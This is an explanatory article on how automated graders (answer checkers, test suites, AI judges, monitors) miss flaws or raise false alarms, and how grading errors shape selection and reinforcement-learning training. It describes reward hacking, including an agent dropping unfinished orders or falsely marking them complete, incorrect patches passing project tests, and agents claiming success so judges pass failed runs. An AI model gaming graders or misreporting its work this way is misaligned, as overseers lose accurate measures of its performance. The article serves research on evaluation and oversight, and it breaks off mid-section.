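# Missed flaws and false alarms in automated graders, and what a model trained against them learns

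## How automated graders score a model, and the two ways they err

An automated grader is a program or an AI model that scores another model's work. Developers use graders to compare models, to pick the best of several answers, and to train models. In training, the score serves as a reward, and reinforcement learning, the standard method, adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. For mathematics and code, the reward now often comes from an ordinary program that compares an answer with a key or runs code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, attributes the appeal of such rewards to their low cost, the absence of human labelling, and a widespread assumption that they are hard to game.

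Automated graders pass some flawed work and reject some sound work. AI judges tend to pass flawed work far more often than they reject sound work. A model trained against such a grader may still learn the intended skill, but more slowly because part of the reward is noise, or it may learn to produce the kind of bad work that the grader passes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which reward rises during training while correctness falls, so the outcome can be worse than slower learning.

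The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. The training reward is the score the imperfect grader gives an output. The true reward is the score an error-free grader would give the same output; experimenters usually approximate it with a much stronger grader. Reward hacking means raising the training reward without doing what the designers wanted to measure.

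### The kinds of grader

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader broadly as "logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance", and divides automated graders into code and models. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Models can grade open-ended work, but they cost more and their verdicts can vary from run to run.

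Answer checkers and test suites are code. An answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes asking the model to put the answer to a maths problem in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could find and check it. A test suite runs the model's program on prepared inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones.

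An AI judge is a language model instructed to score an output. In a sample prompt from OpenAI's *Graders* documentation, which covers a service the company is now retiring, an answer scores 1 if it matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if its meaning is somewhat similar, and 0 otherwise.

A rubric judge is an AI judge that works through a list of weighted criteria and answers yes or no to each. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts its criteria into essential, important, optional and "pitfall", meaning a common mistake or omission. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way to compute the score, which is to add the weights of the desired properties the judge finds and the undesired ones it does not find, then divide by the total weight. Suppose a rubric lists two desired properties, with weights 5 and 3, and one undesired property with weight 2. An answer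 that has the first desired property but neither of the others should score (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. If the judge wrongly credits it with the second desired property, the score rises to 1.0, even though the judge was right about the other two properties.

A learned reward model is a neural network trained on comparisons or labels to output a score directly. DeepSeek built one for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of responses and another for safety from 106,000 prompts whose responses were labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training.

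A monitor reads the record of what an AI agent did and flags misconduct. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task in which an agent reconciles delivery orders and sees a score equal to the share of orders marked complete. The agent can raise that score honestly, or it can cheat by dropping unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete without doing the work. The monitor has to distinguish this cheating from honest mistakes that produce the same misleading score. A monitor counts an output as flawed only if the agent was dishonest, so it should pass an honest failure that a test suite would reject.

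### Four outcomes and the rates that describe them

Once a grader's score comes down to pass or reject, every verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Grader passes the output | Grader rejects or flags the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is sound** | Correct pass (rate 1 − f) | False alarm (rate f) |
| **Output is flawed** | Missed flaw (rate m) | Caught flaw (rate r) |

The miss rate m is the share of flawed outputs that the grader passes. Flaw recall r is the share that it catches, so r = 1 − m. The false-alarm rate f is the share of sound outputs that it rejects. Each rate is computed from only one row of the table, m and r from the flawed outputs and f from the sound ones.

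A test suite with no empty-list case misses a flaw when it passes a program that crashes on an empty list. A checker that compares text character by character raises a false alarm when it rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2". Anthropic describes a subtler false alarm, found in an audit of the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench. A task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests check only one place, so an agent that saves a good script elsewhere fails.

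Whether a grade is an error can depend on what the designers wanted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved a simulated flight-booking problem through a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader failed it, although the customer got a better result than the expected solution. The failing grade was a false alarm if the task was meant to test serving the customer, but correct if it was meant to test following the policy. Gupta and Joshi similarly note that in mathematics, accepting a right answer reached through bad reasoning is a missed flaw only if the reward should reflect the reasoning.

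Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, combines the two error rates:

J = 1 − m − f

J is also the pass rate of sound outputs minus the pass rate of flawed ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for any grader that passes both kinds equally often, such as one that tosses a coin or passes everything. A negative J means the grader passes flawed outputs more often than sound ones.

"False positive" has two opposite meanings in the literature, which can mislead anyone who looks up these rates. Research on answer checkers treats a correct answer as the positive case, so *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses "false positive" for an incorrect solution that receives a reward. Research on detectors treats the problem being detected as the positive case, as a medical test does with a disease.

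| What happened | Term in research on checkers | Term in research on detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed output passes (missed flaw) | False positive | False negative |
| Sound output rejected (false alarm) | False negative | False positive |

*BenchShield* (2026), which concerns reward hacking in agent evaluations, follows the detector convention. A language model looking for hacking with only agents' transcripts and reported outcomes had a 65% false-negative rate and a 62.5% false-positive rate on 40 sampled runs, so m = 0.65 and f = 0.625. J is therefore −0.275, which is worse than tossing a coin. J is the same under either convention, because swapping the labels only swaps the two rates subtracted.

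### Why a lenient grader can look accurate

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 80 are flawed. The grader passes 95% of the sound outputs and 70% of the flawed ones, so m = 0.70, f = 0.05 and J = 0.25. The same grader then scores a harder batch, in which half the outputs are flawed.

| | 80 of 1,000 flawed | 500 of 1,000 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs passed | 874 | 475 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 46 | 25 |
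| Flawed outputs passed | 56 | 350 |
| Flawed outputs caught | 24 | 150 |
| Accuracy (share of verdicts that are right) | 89.8% | 62.5% |
| Flawed share of what passes | 6% | 42% |

The grader is the same in both columns. Its accuracy fell by 27 points because flawed outputs, which it handles badly, became more common. Even the 89.8% is below the 92% that a grader would score on the easier batch by passing every output unread. The grader does little as a filter in either column, cutting the flawed share from 8% to 6% in one and from 50% to 42% in the other.

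These proportions are close to those in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which had fourteen language models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. People had found about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. The best voting rule, which rejected feedback when at least four judges objected, passed 95.5% of the valid feedback but caught only 30.9% of the invalid. The paper notes that high overall accuracy often hides this weakness, because so little of the feedback is invalid.

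Accuracy can even pick the wrong grader. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 samples, 83 of which are violations. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). The paper argues for J because, when a judge compares two models, the difference it measures is the true difference multiplied by J. The example grader shows this too. Its pass rates on the two batches are 93% and 82.5%, a gap of 10.5 points, which is a quarter of the real 42-point gap in quality.

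J also has a weakness, because it weights both error rates equally. A harsh grader with m = 0.05 and f = 0.70 also has a J of 0.25. On the batch with 80 flawed outputs, it would pass only 280, of which 4 would be flawed, and reject 644 sound ones. Anyone choosing between the lenient grader and the harsh one needs to know m and f separately.

### From a verdict to a change in the model

Filtering leaves the model as it was. Training changes it, and many current systems do so with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of outputs (DeepSeek used 16). The grader scores each one. The algorithm then converts each score into an "advantage":

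advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

An output that scored above its group's average has a positive advantage, so the update makes it more likely, while an output that scored below the average becomes less likely. Rad and colleagues compare this process to natural selection, in which variants that beat the population average spread at the expense of the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an output's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the scores of other attempts at the same prompt.

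The scale of a two-valued reward doesn't affect the advantages this formula gives, so scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0 has the same effect as scoring them 1 and −1. But a pass gets a much larger advantage when passes are rare. If 8 of 16 outputs pass, each pass has an advantage of 1. If only one passes, its advantage is about 3.9, and each of the 15 failures has an advantage of about −0.26.

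If all 16 outputs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens whenever a prompt is far too easy or far too hard. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only prompts with mixed results. With this step added to its other changes, DAPO's score on a mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50.

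Grading errors interfere with this arithmetic most on hard prompts. If all sixteen attempts at a problem are wrong, an error-free grader rejects them all and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The lenient grader from the example passes each wrong answer with probability 0.70. If its misses fall at random, it will pass some answers and reject others in more than 99% of such groups, and each time the update will arbitrarily favour some wrong answers over others. A stricter grader that passes just one of the sixteen gives that wrong answer an advantage of 3.9, the largest possible in a group of that size.

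A single false alarm among fifteen correct passes has an equally large effect in the opposite direction, −3.9 for a sound output. The two errors are symmetric within one update, but their effects can differ over many updates if the grader repeats its mistakes. When the grader keeps rejecting a sound output, the policy produces that output less often, so the mistake recurs less often, as long as the policy has other sound outputs that pass. A flawed output that keeps passing becomes more common wherever it outscores the alternatives, so the grader rewards it more often. This loop depends on whether the policy can learn to produce the feature that the grader overlooks. A missed flaw tied to such a feature is an exploitable miss, which can exist even when the miss rate is low at the start of training.

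## Which graders miss flaws and which raise false alarms

Programs that compare an answer with a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Test suites err mostly by passing wrong programs, and AI judges by passing flawed work, although the best judges of 2026 make both kinds of error almost equally often on some tasks. Each pattern has exceptions. Every error rate depends on which outputs the grader evaluated and who supplied the true labels, so a miss rate from one task may not hold on another.

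### Answer checkers and test suites

Answer checkers often reject correct answers written in unfamiliar notation, but they rarely pass wrong ones, because few wrong answers match the key by accident. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to a set of competition maths problems and passed no wrong ones.

Test suites, by contrast, miss flaws that their tests don't cover. Gupta and Joshi report that giving the coding benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests lowered models' pass rates by as much as 28.9%. A longer suite can also reject correct programs. On another benchmark, MBPP, the original tests passed 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong.

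*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) deliberately searched for such gaps. In the main audit, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote incorrect patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects, and each project's own tests then ran on them. In 14 of the 49 tasks, at least one incorrect patch passed. Nine of these tasks had a passing patch in the model's first round of attempts, and the other five had one only after the model had seen logs of its failures. All 14 came from two of the 12 projects, astropy and Django. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks for coding agents, the model got an incorrect patch past the tests in a single attempt on 4 of 16 tasks.

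These figures are the shares of tasks whose tests have a gap that a model could find with enough effort. They are not miss rates, because one successful patch marks the whole task as weak. The label "incorrect" also depends on how Claude wrote the patches, since running the project's tests shows only whether a patch passes.

To see whether the gaps matter in ordinary use, Rajan compared 134 published sets of model results on the same 49 tasks. Among tasks that human developers had rated equally difficult, success rates were about 14 percentage points higher on the weak tasks than on the others. This difference would be expected if graders were accepting wrong patches, but the weak tasks may also be easier in ways the ratings do not capture. The 134 sets of results are also much less independent than they look, because they all cover the same 49 tasks.

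### Fourteen judges and 366 student programs

Jain and colleagues measured how far AI judges lean towards acceptance. They used 366 faulty programs that students had written for 69 introductory Python assignments. Fourteen language models each corrected the programs and wrote line-by-line feedback for the students. The same models then judged all the feedback. The researchers prompted each judge to find the student's mistakes, compare them with the corrected program, and label each piece of feedback valid or invalid, with a short analysis.

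Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Feedback counted as invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code the student had not written. The new labels, for five of the six models, took an estimated 200 hours.

Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback (a false-alarm rate below 4%) but typically less than 25% of the invalid feedback (a miss rate above 75%). Only 2% of the invalid items were caught by all fourteen judges, and more than a quarter were missed by all of them.

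Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge. Because only about 7.5% of the items were invalid, a judge that recognised 96% of valid items and 25% of invalid ones would be more accurate than Gemini (about 91% against 82%), despite having a lower Youden's J (0.21 against 0.37).

Judges this lenient usually overestimate the model they are judging, but their estimates vary widely. The experts found 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. Depending on the judge, a developer could have concluded that nearly all of the model's feedback was valid or that a quarter of it was wrong.

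### Newer judges

The judges in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and the task was unusual. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges, including much stronger ones, on 1,019 recorded runs of AI agents using websites, phones and desktop computers. Each judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, looked at the last five screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed its task. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements.

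Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, passed 11.1% of the failed runs and rejected 8.9% of the successful ones. The open model Qwen3-VL-30B passed 53.7% of the failed runs and rejected almost none of the successful ones. Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest. Part of that gap exists because 57% of the runs had failed. A few judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, leaned towards rejection.

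Even balanced judges had trouble with convincing failures. Sun and colleagues also built a harder set of 284 runs, mostly ones that the human labellers had disagreed on. On this set, Claude Opus 4.8 passed about 30% of the failures and rejected about 30% of the successes. Qwen3-VL-30B passed 98.5% of the failures.

In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) asked four judges whether chatbots' answers respected the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two of the researchers, who had backgrounds in human rights, political science and ethics, wrote the questions and labelled the answers. On the 3,356 answers with clear labels, three of the judges missed violations at a higher rate than they flagged acceptable answers. Fanar, a Qatari model, was the most lenient and passed 74% of the violations it judged. Its provider's safety filter blocked more than half of the violations before Fanar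 could judge them.

The fourth judge, GPT-4o-mini, flagged 252 acceptable answers and missed 112 violations. Its two error rates were nearly equal, because the set held about twice as many acceptable answers as violations. Raad and colleagues treat it as the one judge that over-flags, but it was clearly strict only on borderline answers, which the labellers had called partially aligned. It classed 62% of these as violations, while Fanar passed 91%.

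| Judge | Task, with true labels from people | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge of 14 | Feedback on student programs (Jain and colleagues) | over 75% | under 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same | 46.5% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Agents' computer tasks (Sun and colleagues) | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Same | 12.8% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o | Same | 31.0% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Same | 53.7% | 0.2% |
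| GPT-4o-mini | Human-rights answers (Raad and colleagues) | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same | 18.0% | 8.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Same | 20.9% | 6.8% |
| Fanar | Same | 74.3% | 0.9% |

Other measurements also show that many judges, but not all, lean towards acceptance. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, 60–65% of the three best judges' errors were acceptances of a wrong answer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings, which averaged 96.5% accuracy. On one subset of its test cases, some judges made only wrong acceptances and others made only wrong rejections.

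*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested still newer judges by having them choose the better of two answers, so the judges had no separate miss and false-alarm rates. For the factual questions, both answers reached the right result but one was clearer. Padding an answer or giving it an emotional tone cut GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 94% to 77% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 97% to 84%. All five language-model judges from 2026 marked down the better answer when it was padded. Marking down a padded answer resembles a false alarm more than a missed flaw, although the padding may really make the answer worse.

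### Planted errors in medical answers

The judges of student feedback, computer tasks and human-rights answers all had to catch mistakes that models had made on their own. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted the mistakes, so they knew exactly what a grader should catch. OpenAI's o3 answered medical questions, and a second model inserted one error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a treatment unsafe for the patient. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In about 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

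An AI judge then scored the original and the altered answer separately against the same rubric. On all three medical benchmarks, the two answers most often got the same score. The researchers gave each pair 1 point if the original scored higher, half a point for a tie, and 0 if the altered answer scored higher. A rubric that could not tell the answers apart would average 0.5. The best of the three benchmarks, HealthBench, averaged 0.599.

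The rubric was the main cause. When Farrow and colleagues replaced the judge with two other models, ties remained the most common outcome. Criteria written for a particular question separated the answers better than generic criteria did, averaging 0.61 compared with 0.54. But a specific criterion helped only if it mentioned the detail that the error altered. A judge can follow a rubric correctly and still pass an answer with a dangerous dose if no criterion mentions the dose.

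A separate experiment supports this explanation. It used an existing set of correct and false medical answers, along with detailed rubrics built from the relevant facts. Removing the criteria that checked specific facts raised the share of tied scores on the hardest cases from 3.6% to 39%.

Broader checks caught more of the planted errors but also flagged more of the original answers. With an added criterion for fabricated evidence, the judge caught 90.6% of the invented studies and statistics, but it often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. A grader that searched for evidence on each claim recognised most of the planted errors that the rubrics had missed, but it also flagged at least one claim as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, because the original answers had not been checked for errors.

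### Why judges lean towards acceptance

Researchers have tested several possible causes of leniency by changing one part of the judge's task at a time.

One cause is the set of examples in the judge's prompt. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used the small model Llama 3.1 8B to judge answers to questions about videos. They kept 200 answers from each of two datasets fixed and varied the four worked examples that the judge saw. Two people labelled the answers, and another model settled their disagreements. On the first dataset, the results were:

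| Examples in the prompt | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accepting, 3 rejecting | 33 | 30 |
| 2 accepting, 2 rejecting (first set) | 40 | 42 |
| 2 accepting, 2 rejecting (second set) | 33 | 36 |
| 3 accepting, 1 rejecting | 66 | 7 |

On both datasets, examples of accepted answers made the judge lenient, but examples of rejected answers did not make it strict. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers, so the rejected examples only offset that tendency. Their figures fit this explanation poorly, because with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as the human labellers did. Also, only one set of examples contained mostly accepted answers, and it had a different mix of question types from the other sets.

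The effect may have helped make graders in earlier studies lenient. The worked example printed with Jain and colleagues' judging prompt shows feedback labelled valid, though they did not test whether this influenced the results. In Raad and colleagues' study, adding two acceptable answers and two violations as examples cut Fanar's miss rate from 74% to 55%, but the other three judges changed little.

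In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, longer and more detailed prompts also made judges stricter in almost every case. The leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long one.

Judges may also be lenient because of what the agent says about its own run. Sun and colleagues argue that a failed run often passes because the agent ends by claiming success. In their tests, removing the text of the run lowered judges' accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while showing a different selection of screenshots moved accuracy by less than half a point. Removing only the agent's reasoning and keeping its list of actions lowered it by only 1.8 points, so a large part of the useful text was a record of what the agent did. They did not test whether the judges' heavy reliance on text causes the leniency.

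*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) offers more direct evidence from a small test with 24 pairs. Judges checking whether documents were up to date missed problems when they also received an incomplete record. When the judges were warned about the record, or it was given less authority, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most or all of the problems it had caused them to miss, but the false alarms also returned. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, without weighing the two case by case.

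Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, likewise found that the material shown to a judge mattered more than the choice of judge. They compared three judges, whose prices differed at least tenfold, on seven benchmarks. A more expensive judge may therefore do little to reduce leniency if it lacks the information needed to see the flaw.

A judge's measured leniency also depends partly on how convincing the flawed work is. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a judge that worked without reference answers. The share of flaws it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote the answers became stronger.

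A more speculative explanation is that a judge may overlook errors made by a model from the same family because both lack the same knowledge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, suggests this but does not test it. Raad and colleagues found that judges agreed slightly less with human labels on answers from their own model family, by 1 to 3 points. Their measure combines missed violations with false alarms, so it does not show that the judges missed more violations in those answers.

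### What decides the direction

Graders of the same kind can err in opposite directions. In Rajan's audit, the projects' existing tests let wrong patches through, so Rajan had a language model write new tests to block them. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 raised a false alarm by rejecting the reference solution. One of them expected a Django function to decode HTML symbols, though the function is meant to encode them. An AI judge that reviewed the new tests missed such flaws. In a sample of eight tests it had approved, six were faulty.

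Reward models can also be strict. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, passed 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers were corrupted on purpose, which may have made them easier to spot than natural mistakes. Because a reward model produces a score, the balance between its errors also depends on where developers set the pass mark.

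How many correct answers a checker rejects depends on its configuration. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in different forms. One checker also passes answers that are off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more. Even a formal proof checker can pass flawed work, because it confirms that a proof establishes the given statement, but that statement may not express the problem its author intended.

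Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a grader misses flaws or raises false alarms depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its type. The measurements above support this. A grader that requires work to match an expected form tends to reject sound work that looks different, and it rejects even the reference solution when the expected form is wrong. A grader that looks for particular faults tends to miss any that its tests, rubric or prompt leave out. Developers can therefore make only a first guess about a grader's errors from whether it is a test suite or an AI judge, and they can check that guess by labelling a sample of the outputs it will grade.

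## What random grading errors do to selection and training

The effect of a grader's miss rate and false-alarm rate on a model depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is sound. A policy cannot learn to trigger or avoid random errors, whereas it could learn to use a certain word if every answer containing that word passed. When errors are random, simple arithmetic gives the quality of the answers a grader selects, and a short derivation gives the direction in which training moves the policy.

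### Sampling until an answer passes

One simple way to use a grader is to draw answers from a model until one passes. Let a be the share of the model's answers that are sound. An answer is sound and passes with probability a(1 − f), and it is flawed and passes with probability (1 − a)m. Therefore:

share of passed answers that are sound = a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)m]

The denominator is the pass rate, the chance that an answer passes. The average number of tries is 1 divided by the pass rate.

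False alarms increase the computation needed to find an answer that passes, while missed flaws limit how accurate the passing answers can be. For example, suppose only 2% of answers to a hard task are sound. A strict grader that rejects 20% of sound answers and passes no flawed ones will pass 1.6% of all answers. Finding one that passes takes about 62 tries, but it is always sound. A lenient grader that passes every sound answer and 20% of flawed ones needs only about 5 tries, but the answer it passes is sound just 9% of the time.

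Expressed in odds, the same formula means that a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is sound by (1 − f)/m. For the lenient grader this factor is 5, which turns odds of 2 to 98 into 10 to 98. For 90% of passed answers on this task to be sound, the factor would have to be 441. A grader with no false alarms would then need a miss rate of about 0.23%. One that rejected a fifth of sound answers would need about 0.18%, so even a large false-alarm rate hardly changes the requirement.

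Real systems cannot sample forever. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of submitting a sound answer within N tries. It is the share given by the formula above, multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the pass rate. For the two graders and an error-free one, this gives:

| Tries allowed | No errors | Strict (f = 20%, m = 0) | Lenient (m = 20%, f = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
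| 1 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 80.1% | 9.3% |

With three tries or fewer, the lenient grader does slightly better because it never rejects a correct answer. After that it falls behind, and by 100 tries its success rate has stopped rising. At that point, the strict grader has led to no submission in 20% of cases, while the lenient one has led to a wrong submission in 91%. Iyengar also proves that missed flaws lower the chance of success by at most N times m, the number of tries multiplied by the rate of missed flaws. A grader that misses one flaw in a thousand therefore lowers the chance of success by at most one percentage point over ten tries.

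*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared this kind of calculation with actual resampling. It paired each of 12 models as a solver with each of the same 12 as a grader, and let the solver try up to ten times. Across the 144 pairs, the gain predicted from a single round of grading tracked the measured gain. The match was closer with ten tries than with three, as expected, because the formula describes the long run.

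The formula applies to one task at a time, and averages over many tasks can be misleading. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages a 27% solve rate on MATH benchmark problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer on 96% of problems. Iyengar reports that the measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. More sampling eventually raises the share of problems with at least one correct answer to 98%, but the accuracy of a majority vote among the answers stays near 43%.

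### Weaker models and the price of a wrong answer

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on real code. They had models write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. They used the benchmarks' original tests as the grader and much longer test suites to determine the true labels.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. For several of them, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of resampling could have closed the gap. The formula partly explains the larger share of wrong programs, since lowering a also lowers the share of passed programs that are sound, even if m stays the same. Iyengar found that the miss rate, the share of a model's wrong programs that pass the tests, rises as models get stronger,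 but stronger models also write fewer wrong programs.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave 1 point for a correct submission, 0 for submitting nothing, and a penalty of between 0 and 8 points for a wrong answer. When the penalty was 4 points, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in the test, even with free computation. Extra tries do harm because the easy tasks pass early, leaving mostly hard ones, where a is small and a pass is more likely to be a missed flaw. When the penalty was high enough, the best policy was not to try at all. For some models, though, the share of wrong submissions rose slowly, and many more tries were worthwhile when the penalty was low.

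The misses in this experiment were concentrated in a subset of tasks with poor tests, which produced most of the effect. The original tests raised no false alarms. Stroebl and colleagues consider false alarms a lesser problem because more sampling overcomes them, except when a grader rejects every sound answer to a problem. In that case f is 1 for that problem, and more sampling doesn't help.

### Graders that give a score

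When a grader gives a score, raising the pass mark lowers the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate. A ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of sound answers that pass, 1 − f, against the share of flawed answers that pass, m, at every pass mark. The factor (1 − f)/m is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the point on the curve for the chosen pass mark.

In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this to find the limit on accuracy with such a grader. As the pass mark rises, the chosen point moves towards the origin, and the factor approaches the slope of the curve there. On the task with 2% sound answers, a slope of 50 at the origin would cap accuracy at about 50%, however much computation the developer used. The limit disappears only if some sound answers outscore every flawed one. Drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest score leads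 to the same limit.

Accuracy with few samples is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy with many. Accuracy depends on how the grader treats low-scoring answers (the top right of the curve) when there are few samples, and on how it ranks the best-looking answers (the bottom left) when there are many. Dorner and colleagues prove that the shape of the curve at one end barely constrains its shape at the other. In their experiments, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B graded a smaller model's answers to school mathematics problems, and gave equal accuracy at low sample counts but clearly different accuracy at higher ones.

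### How J sets the direction of training

Rad and colleagues derive how GRPO shifts the policy on average when grading errors are random. For each prompt, they model the policy as producing either a flawed output, with probability p, or a sound one, with probability 1 − p.

If a pass gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0, a sound output receives 1 − f on average, where f is the false alarm rate, and a flawed one receives m, the rate of missed flaws. The difference is J = 1 − f − m. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so a sound output's average advantage is J/σ higher than a flawed one's.

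The policy's preference between the two can be written as log-odds, z = log(p/(1 − p)). Raising z slightly increases the log-probability of a flawed output at rate 1 − p and reduces that of a sound one at rate p. The update weights these rates by the advantages. Averaged over outputs, it changes z at a rate of −ηp(1 − p)J/σ, where η is the learning rate. Finally, a small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the result:

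rate of change of p = −(ηJ/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive when p is strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction. The flawed share falls towards zero if J is positive, doesn't change systematically if J is zero, and grows towards one if J is negative. The squared terms make learning slow when p is near 0 or 1. At p = 1 learning stops completely, because the policy never produces a sound output for the grader to reward.

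Rad and colleagues describe this as noise changing the speed of learning but not its outcome. Their equation 9, which compares the speed of noisy and clean training, makes the ratio proportional to 1/J when it should be proportional to J. The text beside it has the relation right, saying that training takes about twice as many steps when J = 0.5. Even the correct relation is approximate, because errors also change σ.

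The paper extends the result to many kinds of sound and flawed answers. The most common sound approach tends to displace the others, while the flawed answers become more equal in frequency. When J is positive, no flawed answer can take over, because each has the same chance of passing. This no longer holds when some flawed answers pass more reliably than others.

### The same J with different signals

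Both graders in the sampling example have a J of 0.8, so training against either should eventually succeed. But they give a policy very different information. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at the task on which 2% of answers are sound:

| Groups of 16 attempts, 2% sound | No errors | Strict (f = 20%) | Lenient (m = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Groups with mixed verdicts | 28% | 23% | 98% |
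| Mixed groups that contain a sound answer | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Passed answers that are sound | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Average speed of learning, relative to no errors | 1 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

With the strict grader, every attempt fails in most groups, so the model learns nothing from those groups, but any attempt that passes is sound. Almost every group produces an update with the lenient grader, but 72% of those updates come from groups with no sound answer.

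In the equation for p, these useless updates cancel out because they move probability from one flawed answer to another. The difference in average learning speed comes from σ. The lenient grader passes 21.6% of answers and the strict one 1.6%, so the lenient grader's σ is about three times as large, which shrinks the advantage of a sound answer. With very large groups, the model would learn 3.3 times as fast from the strict grader, but with groups of 16 it learns only 1.6 times as fast, because it learns nothing from so many of the strict grader's groups.

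On an easy task the ranking reverses, and the lenient grader trains the model faster. When 98% of answers are sound, the lenient grader's rejections are rare and always right, while the strict grader rejects many sound answers for every flawed one. Training then runs at 0.81 of the clean speed with the lenient grader and 0.51 with the strict one. The lenient grader is also better late in training, once the policy has mastered the task. According to Rad and colleagues, the flawed share eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² without false alarms, where t is training time, but only in proportion to 1/t with them. If grading errors are purely random, the more harmful kind therefore shifts from misses to false alarms as sound answers go from rare to nearly universal.

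### Why training can pass the sampling ceiling

The J result seems to contradict the sampling formula. Of the answers the lenient grader passes, 9% are sound no matter how many samples a developer draws, but training on its verdicts should drive the share of flawed answers to zero.

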